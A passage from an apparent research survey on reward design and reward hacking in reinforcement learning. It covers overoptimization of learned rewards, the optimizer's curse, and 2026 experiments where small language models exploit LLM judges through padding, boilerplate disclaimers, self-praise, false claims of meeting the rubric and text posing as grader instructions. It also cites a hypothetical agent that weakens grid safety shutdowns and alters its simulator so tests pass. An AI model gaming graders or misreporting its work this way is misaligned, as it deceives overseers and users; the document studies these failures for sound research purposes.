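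In *medR* (2026), reward code that GPT-5 wrote for treating sepsis scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence. The paper attributes this to the agent pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Some generated rewards fail even at the stated task. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions a reward for folding a chair that encouraged unfolding it, and a search that produced pushing when the designers wanted picking up.

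More elaborate searches may not add the missing terms. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the programs in a tree so that the model can return to an abandoned idea or combine parts of several good ones, and it reports better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that only four of 30 design choices clearly helped and that extra rounds brought diminishing gains. The paper says the likely reason is that most programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, later rounds probably won't add a constraint that the model left out of its early drafts.

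### Searching without a fitness function

Because constraints get lost in F, the human-written measure of performance, some researchers have tried to do without it. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka automates the improvement of a reward but still needs people to define good performance. In their system, language models derive the measures of success from a written description. The average program it produces fails, so they recommend running the search several times. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model or vision-language model picks the best racing-game agent in each round, and a person can add comments.

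Visual analysis of the trained robot's behaviour seems to help. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on the Reward Design Agent, which uses this analysis alongside the usual statistics. GPT-4.1 scored its policies 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for those from a version of Eureka that used only the statistics.

This method puts a live critic back into the system, between training runs, and the critic can only judge what it sees. A video can easily show whether a robot has pressed a button, but not how hard it is pressing on someone's arm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the Reward Design Agent performed less consistently on patient care and humanoid movement. Human raters also had trouble with these tasks. Their judgements of whether the robot had completed the task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for table-top tasks, but only 0.36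 for patient care and 0.26 for the humanoid.

### Code compared with a live critic

If the simulator reports contact force, one line of code can penalize too much of it, and the program will apply that line exactly at every step. The program also needs almost no computing power to run. Gao and colleagues criticize methods that use a language model for live scoring because they need too many calls and give inconsistent answers. With code, most of the computing power goes into searching for a good reward function. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka need many full training runs, and each of Eureka's searches took up to a day on eight powerful graphics processors.

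Code also gives consistent rewards only once someone has chosen a program. In the larger key-and-door room, Wang and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation in success came from which program the model wrote, and little from chance in training, though the estimate is rough.

People can read and correct the code before training starts. The person who commented on the running humanoid spotted the missing torso penalty by reading the code, and no one could have found it by inspecting a reward model's millions of weights. However, a plausible name can make a mistake in the formula easy to miss, as with Eureka's spin penalty, so a reader has to work out what each term does at extreme values, which a trained agent may well reach.

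The more basic limit is that a program can refer only to the variables it receives. If the simulator has no variable for the vase, the reward can't account for it. Models sometimes write programs that use variables that don't exist. In *PROF* (2025), a generated program made up a variable for the previous action and penalized changes from it, and performance fell. A vision-language critic given images of the same room could penalize the broken vase even if no engineer had defined a variable for it.

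When the variables do exist, the model still has to decide beforehand which of them matter. People often make this decision for it. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, starts its search from a specification that already contains the metrics and constraints. A general rule, such as penalizing movement of anything except the box, can shorten the list. That rule would protect the vase without naming it, but it would also penalize opening a door or brushing against a curtain. It would soon need its own list of exceptions, as in McCarthy's qualification problem.

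## Why optimizing against a critic selects its errors

Every critic makes mistakes, and a search for high scores is much more likely to find them than random sampling is.

### A veto on 10,000 plans

Suppose a planner drafts 10,000 plans, of which 2,000 break an unstated constraint. The critic passes all 8,000 good plans and 40 (2%) of the bad ones. About 0.5% of the 8,040 passed plans are bad, so a plan drawn from them at random would almost certainly be fine.

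But the planner picks the passed plan with the highest task score, and cutting corners often raises that score, as when the robot saves two steps by driving through the vase. Suppose that the 100 highest-scoring plans all break the constraint and the next one is good. The planner then chooses a violator unless the critic rejects all 100. If each has a separate 2% chance of passing, the probability of a bad choice is

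1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The same critic and the same plans now give an 87% chance of a bad result. More search raises that chance. With only ten violators at the top, it would be 18%, and with 1,000, a bad result would be practically certain.

Keeping the chance below 1% with 100 violators at the top requires a false-pass rate of about 0.01%. That rate is also hard to verify, because a tester would have to show the critic about 30,000 bad plans without a single false pass to be 95% confident of it. By comparison, one of the tests of Claude Code's reviewer used 1,053 dangerous commands.

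Rao, Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). A model attempted each problem several times, an automatic verifier marked the answers, and human experts rechecked a sample of those that passed. Among problems that took two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, 28% of the passed answers were wrong. The share was 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. When a model rarely solves a problem, most of its answers are wrong, so wrong answers make up a larger share of those that pass. If a verifier passes 2% of wrong answers, about 2% of passed answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, but about two-thirds are wrong when it is right once in 100 attempts.

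Two language models that rechecked the same answers found far fewer of the errors. For the hardest group, they put the share of wrong answers at 24% and 13%.

Extra attempts can therefore do net harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalized programs that pass their tests but contain bugs, and found that the benefit of repeated attempts soon shrank and then became negative. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's single-attempt accuracy is correlated with its false-pass rate, so a false-pass rate measured on one actor's plans may be wrong for another's.

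### Independent errors and blind spots

The 87% figure assumes that the critic's errors are independent, so that each bad plan has a separate 2% chance of passing. This is unlikely if the top 100 plans all take the same short cut, because the critic will probably pass all of them or none. The chance that it passes this short cut is only 2% if its blind spots are unrelated to which short cuts are advantageous, but 100% if a blind spot covers it. Someone who knows only the average false-pass rate can't tell which case applies.

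Using more critics may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that nine leading language-model judges are worth only about two independent votes.

Training makes a critic's blind spots much more dangerous. If a critic misses only the 2% of broken vases that end up behind a curtain, its false-pass rate rises towards 100% as the robot learns to hide every vase it breaks. The robot can't learn to exploit independent errors in this way. If a critic randomly passes 20% of bad behaviour and rejects 10% of good behaviour, good behaviour still earns an average reward of 0.9 and bad behaviour 0.2, so training still moves the robot towards good behaviour, but more slowly.

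Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers exactly, apart from errors that the researchers planted. Marking a random 20% of wrong answers as correct delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

When a checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an error-free checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and to make up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start of training, and on whether answers with that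 habit tended to be right or wrong.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. In another version, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off too early. The researchers halved the accepted range so that only errors in one direction passed. The checker initially made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

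These errors were planted in a very simple task, and some naturally occurring errors do less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which faulty software tests inflated the training reward by more than 8 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems. They also warn that random errors are not always harmless, since one model's training collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

### True value plus error

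A critic that gives scores raises the same problem in a continuous form. Write a plan's score S as its true value V plus the critic's error X:

S = V + X

A plan can score highly because it is good or because the critic overrates it, so choosing the highest scores selects for both. Suppose that V and X are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), with averages of zero. If V has variance 1 and X has variance σ², the expected true value of a plan with score S is

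E[V | S] = S / (1 + σ²)

With σ² = 1, half of any high score is error on average. The best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. More search widens the gap between score and value, but it still finds better plans.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It can occur even when the critic isn't too generous on average. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

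Their remedy is to shrink each estimate according to how noisy it is, as the formula above does, and this can change which plan is chosen. A plan that scores 4 on a kind of task where σ² = 3 has an expected value of 1, while a plan that scores 3 where σ² = 0.5 has an expected value of 2, so the lower-scoring plan is the better choice.

More search stops helping if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential function. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One plan in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. Nearly every plan that scores above 10 does so because of error, and the average true value of these plans is about 0.3. For plans that score above 100, the average is about 0.03, so stricter selection gives worse plans on average.

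Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the critic's error is independent of a plan's true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the selected plans falls back to that of an average plan. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

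A critic that answers yes or no, or gives marks from 0 to 10, can only be wrong by a limited amount, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. But the critic can still have blind spots. If it gives the same top mark to a careful robot and to one that hides the broken vase, the robot that hides the vase comes out ahead because it saves two steps.

### When a proxy can be hacked

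These calculations depend on how the errors are distributed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe however the search proceeds. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

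Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. Leaving things out of a reward can therefore be safe, depending on how much they are worth together.

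This robot has only eight possible plans. Most learning systems can vary the probability of each action continuously, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

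By this standard, practically every critic used as a reward is hackable. But the definition is very strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes in typical human driving, yet the policy that optimized speed did worse than the human drivers.

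### Early measurements with learned rewards

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how much optimization a learned reward can withstand, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

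They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on the proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. The curves that fitted the gold score best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

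R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α describes how quickly the gain grows at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

The distance d measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new and original policies. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d ≈ 1.2 for 10 samples, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000.

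With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain on the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and that form then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The two methods' distances from the original model are not comparable. Reinforcement learning moved much further for the same improvement, and a policy can also change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

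Larger proxy models reduced β smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher, while α stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model as the actor didn't make overoptimization noticeably worse, but the study compared only two actor sizes.

The gold score fell, so the proxy's errors were not independent and normally distributed. If they had been, more optimization would always have helped. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

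The gold model is also only a stand-in for what people want, and it may miss the same problems the proxies miss. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model has never learned to penalize breaking a vase, the gold score will not fall when the actor starts breaking them.

### What later work confirmed and revised

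The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

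Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing among normally distributed values with the help of noisy comparisons, and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. This explains the early rise with √K. It also implies that once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model can't bring much more benefit and risks overoptimization.

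They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy's highest gold score closely fit √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although log M fit about as well for the smallest proxy. More data therefore raises the highest gold score slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

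Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can then gain a high average reward with almost no KL divergence by behaving as before almost all the time and very rarely producing an answer with an enormous score.

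They found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined, whose scores mostly looked close to normal. This makes the extreme failure less likely for such models. But their proof that optimization succeeds with light tails assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they think is probably false in practice.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to much more capable agents that pursue a fixed reward for outcomes. They give the example of a coding agent that runs a power grid and has to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy reward contains a prohibitive amount of information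 about what people want. They also prove that a suitable proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A language model's common sense is useful because it generalizes from one case to another, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. They extend their proof to groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed would probably still be impractical. But this argument assumes that, in any given environment, an agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. Under that assumption, grouping outcomes doesn't make a safe one easier to reach.

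### Why the actor need not intend to deceive

None of these effects requires an actor that is trying to fool the critic. The planner in the first example could write all 10,000 plans before anyone had built the critic, and the highest-scoring plan that passed would still probably be a violator. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so the model can't have learned anything about the critic. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but the gold score still fell.

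Training can also select for a critic's errors without the model intending to exploit them. The model that began its answers with "Certainly" only had to produce the word occasionally for the reward to make it more common. An actor that understood how its critic worked could search for errors on purpose and would presumably find them sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for such systems.

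## Measured exploitation of language-model judges in training

Between May and November 2026, four research teams published experiments in which a small language model trained on a language-model judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. Three of the teams studied rubric-based reinforcement learning, where the judge checks each answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. The experiments support the argument that optimization selects a critic's errors. They also give some idea of which errors an actor finds first and how much damage those errors do.

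### Rubrics and groups of answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run tests on the code. No such check exists for a question about neck pain or an open-ended question in science. A reward model trained on comparisons can score such answers, but it returns a single number with no explanation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this as one reason rubrics have spread. People can read a rubric's criteria and change them to control what training rewards.

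A constitution such as Anthropic's applies to every prompt, while many rubrics cover only one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, print part of a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program calculates the reward:

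R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_K g_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. If the three criteria above were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and the last would score 14/23, or 0.61. An answer that met all three would score 1 even if it added that boiled water is poisonous. Some rubrics also deduct points for particular faults, but someone has to anticipate each fault. A rubric resembles reward code in this respect, except that a language model decides whether each item applies.

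All four teams trained their actors with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that dates from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The actor writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the effect.

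With rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages are about 1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. So when the answers in a group are otherwise about equally good, a slightly higher score for a stock phrase can influence training as much as a large difference in quality would. If all the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from that prompt.

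### Gains that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a rising score was real improvement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training.

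On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. A developer with a limited budget might well have settled for GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria that the answers did not meet. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

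HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics from doctors applied by a different model, showed a similar pattern. The actor trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The actor trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Actors with 14 and 32 billion parameters were no better than the smaller model at avoiding the weak judge's errors, and the share of wrong credits rose by about 25 percentage points in all three.

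Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the explanation that the criterion required. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related claim, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

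### Better rubric scores for worse answers

A rubric can also reward bad answers even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The judges and answers were the same in both comparisons, so the rubric caused the reversal.

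The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of the presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while the share they met of the correctness and omission criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

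Such a rubric rewards length, because each extra sentence may satisfy another criterion and one that satisfies none barely lowers the score. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but the correctness and omission criteria had no such relationship with length.

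Criteria that boilerplate caution can satisfy showed the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, because one sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical question. The added disclaimers satisfied the rubric, but the panel's safety rating of the answers fell slightly.

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The panel graded factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower mark. That may be fair to a patient who has to read the whole answer, but the drop in factual correctness doesn't mean that training made the model less knowledgeable.

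The 78.4% figure also depends partly on the panel's instructions. Without the rubric, the judges were told to rate conciseness and to prefer a short answer with no errors to a long list with several. Judges with neutral instructions might have preferred the trained model more often. The rubrics' contents correlate with the decline, but the researchers did not test for causation by retraining the actor on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. In the corresponding science run, the trained model did better but still won only 37.6% of the comparisons without the rubric. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

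### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly which part of a score is error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the effect of the judge's consistent preferences, and ε is random noise. The actor can learn to raise B but not ε. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

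The researchers planted B themselves to make it visible. One judge scored the answer against the rubric. A second judge looked for a single feature, and the program added 0.5 to the score if the feature was present. The features were certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The actor was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

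The table shows the six settings, out of eight, in which the actor exploited the planted preference. It never learned to use blessings in the instruction tasks or the fixed layout in the health tasks, perhaps because both are rare there.

| Task | Planted preference | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
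| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares answers that did the task well with answers that did it badly during the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in the good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in the bad ones. Features with lower ratios generally took longer to spread, though there were exceptions, and six runs are too few to establish a rule. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often appears in successful answers spreads before the actor has gained much from the bonus.

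Self-praise took the longest to appear, in a run that looked healthy for 400 steps, but it led to the lowest scores. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark, and training without a planted preference raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. The actor that learned to praise itself scored below the untrained model on both.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

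Wang, Hao and colleagues built a bias toward self-praise into their judge, but Wang, Shi and colleagues found a similar weakness in an unmodified judge. Their baseline was a common two-stage method. First, the student model learned to imitate example answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric. The student was then trained with GRPO on verdicts from Qwen3-32B, which used rubrics to judge answers to science questions.

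After 600 steps, the student's answers had an average score of 0.830, but a search for suspicious phrases flagged 75% of them for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. In the paper's excerpt, the student's answer claims that the derivation is complete, that the answer is at least 7,000 words long, and that it meets the criteria. This answer received full marks, while another model's answer, which supplied actual formulas, received 0.648.

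The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text supporting each verdict. The average over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. It fell to 0.404 after a further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading. About half the original score had therefore come from claims that Qwen3-32B credited under the original prompt but could reject when instructed to.

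At step 600, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers in a group for 41.2% of the prompts. Ignoring other reward terms such as length penalties, these answers all had an advantage of zero, so GRPO could not train the model on these prompts to give a real derivation instead of just claiming to have given one.

The habit may have come from the example answers. The model that wrote them was told to maximize the rubric score, and if some of its answers mentioned how well they met the requirements, the student could have copied this before GRPO began. In another run, the researchers removed that instruction. The student then learned to exploit a different blind spot in the judge by writing outlines that told the reader what to discuss or explain, without discussing or explaining it. Regrading lowered the average score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362.

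*OPD Before RL* also reports an actor that barely exploited the same judge. In the first stage of training, this actor wrote its own answers and learned from what the larger model would have written at each word. After GRPO it scored 0.894, and regrading lowered this only to 0.889. Regrading covered only flagged answers, so it could have missed other kinds of exploitation. The same judge and rubrics still led to severe exploitation in one actor and little in the other, so the harm from a judge's blind spot depends on what the actor already tends to write.

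### Which weakness the actor finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned that dependence into a prediction. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the actor produces it and the judge accepts it. If the actor writes N answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

exposure = N × p × a

where p is the share of answers that follow the pattern before training, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should collect in each step. In invented numbers, suppose N is 256 and the judge accepts pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B 30% of the time. An audit of the judge alone would rank A as the greater danger. But if the actor produces A in 0.3% of its answers and B in 4%, A collects about 0.7 rewards per step and B about 3.1, so training should find B first.

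The judges in this study compared each answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, without a rubric. A program that the actor could not influence recorded whether the answer was correct. The researchers used 471 problems to test how often each judge accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier work had shown could fool some judges. These included near-empty answers, bare assertions of correctness and text that poses as an instruction to the grader.

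The actor, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rarely produced these patterns on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 answers fitting any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples of the patterns to a short round of imitation training, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models, so that every pattern was rare in one and common in another. This let them vary how often the actor produced a pattern without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

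Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation, meaning that accepted wrong answers following one pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up at the next check. The pattern with the highest exposure rose first in all 12 runs. The pattern that the judge accepted most often rose first in six, and the one that the actor produced most often rose first in two. In five runs, the first pattern to rise ranked highest on neither acceptance nor production.

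The timing also fit, since each winning pattern had collected a few hundred undeserved rewards before it took off, and the pattern that collected them fastest reached that point first. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one winner and either acceptance or frequency predicted the other. The pattern predicted by exposure won in all six runs.

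A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily actors could exploit it. One judge in the study was a version of another that its developers had trained further as a verifier. It was right more often than the original on the actor's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it also accepted several of the worthless patterns more readily. With the same three starting models and the same hard problems, actors exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

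### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the actor solved about 17% of the time before seeding. None occurred on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. The GRPO formula offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, with reward 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, each accepted answer has an advantage of

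A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If a judge accepts only one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 0.35. In the early training steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted around a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. A worthless answer that passed therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

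A pattern is also less likely to be reinforced on easy problems. Its average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than the actor's typical answer, which is correct on an easy problem. On a hard problem, the typical answer is wrong, so a much lower acceptance rate is enough. This matters to developers because they are most likely to need further training on tasks that the actor usually fails. However, the hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

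### Blocking one pattern

In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and predicted beforehand which of the other patterns would emerge first. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three runs, while those based on the judge's acceptance rate were correct in none. In the fourth run, the predicted pattern did not become more frequent because the judge accepted it hardly more often than the actor's ordinary answers.

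In two of these runs, blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern appeared first. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally appeared first, and another replaced it, appearing only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. The term *nearest unblocked strategy* describes much the same sequence, although here the replacement was the pattern collecting undeserved rewards fastest, which need not resemble the blocked one.

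Exposure also predicts only the first pattern to take over. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the group's average reward rises, and a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it. In several runs, a second pattern took over within 10 to 130 steps.

The study covers one 1.5-billion-parameter actor, mathematics problems with integer answers, and patterns the researchers already knew. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the imitation data, far more than ordinary training material would contain. Three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exploits outside the 14 patterns might appear in a longer run or with a larger actor whose behavior is more varied, and the method can't calculate the exposure of unlisted patterns.

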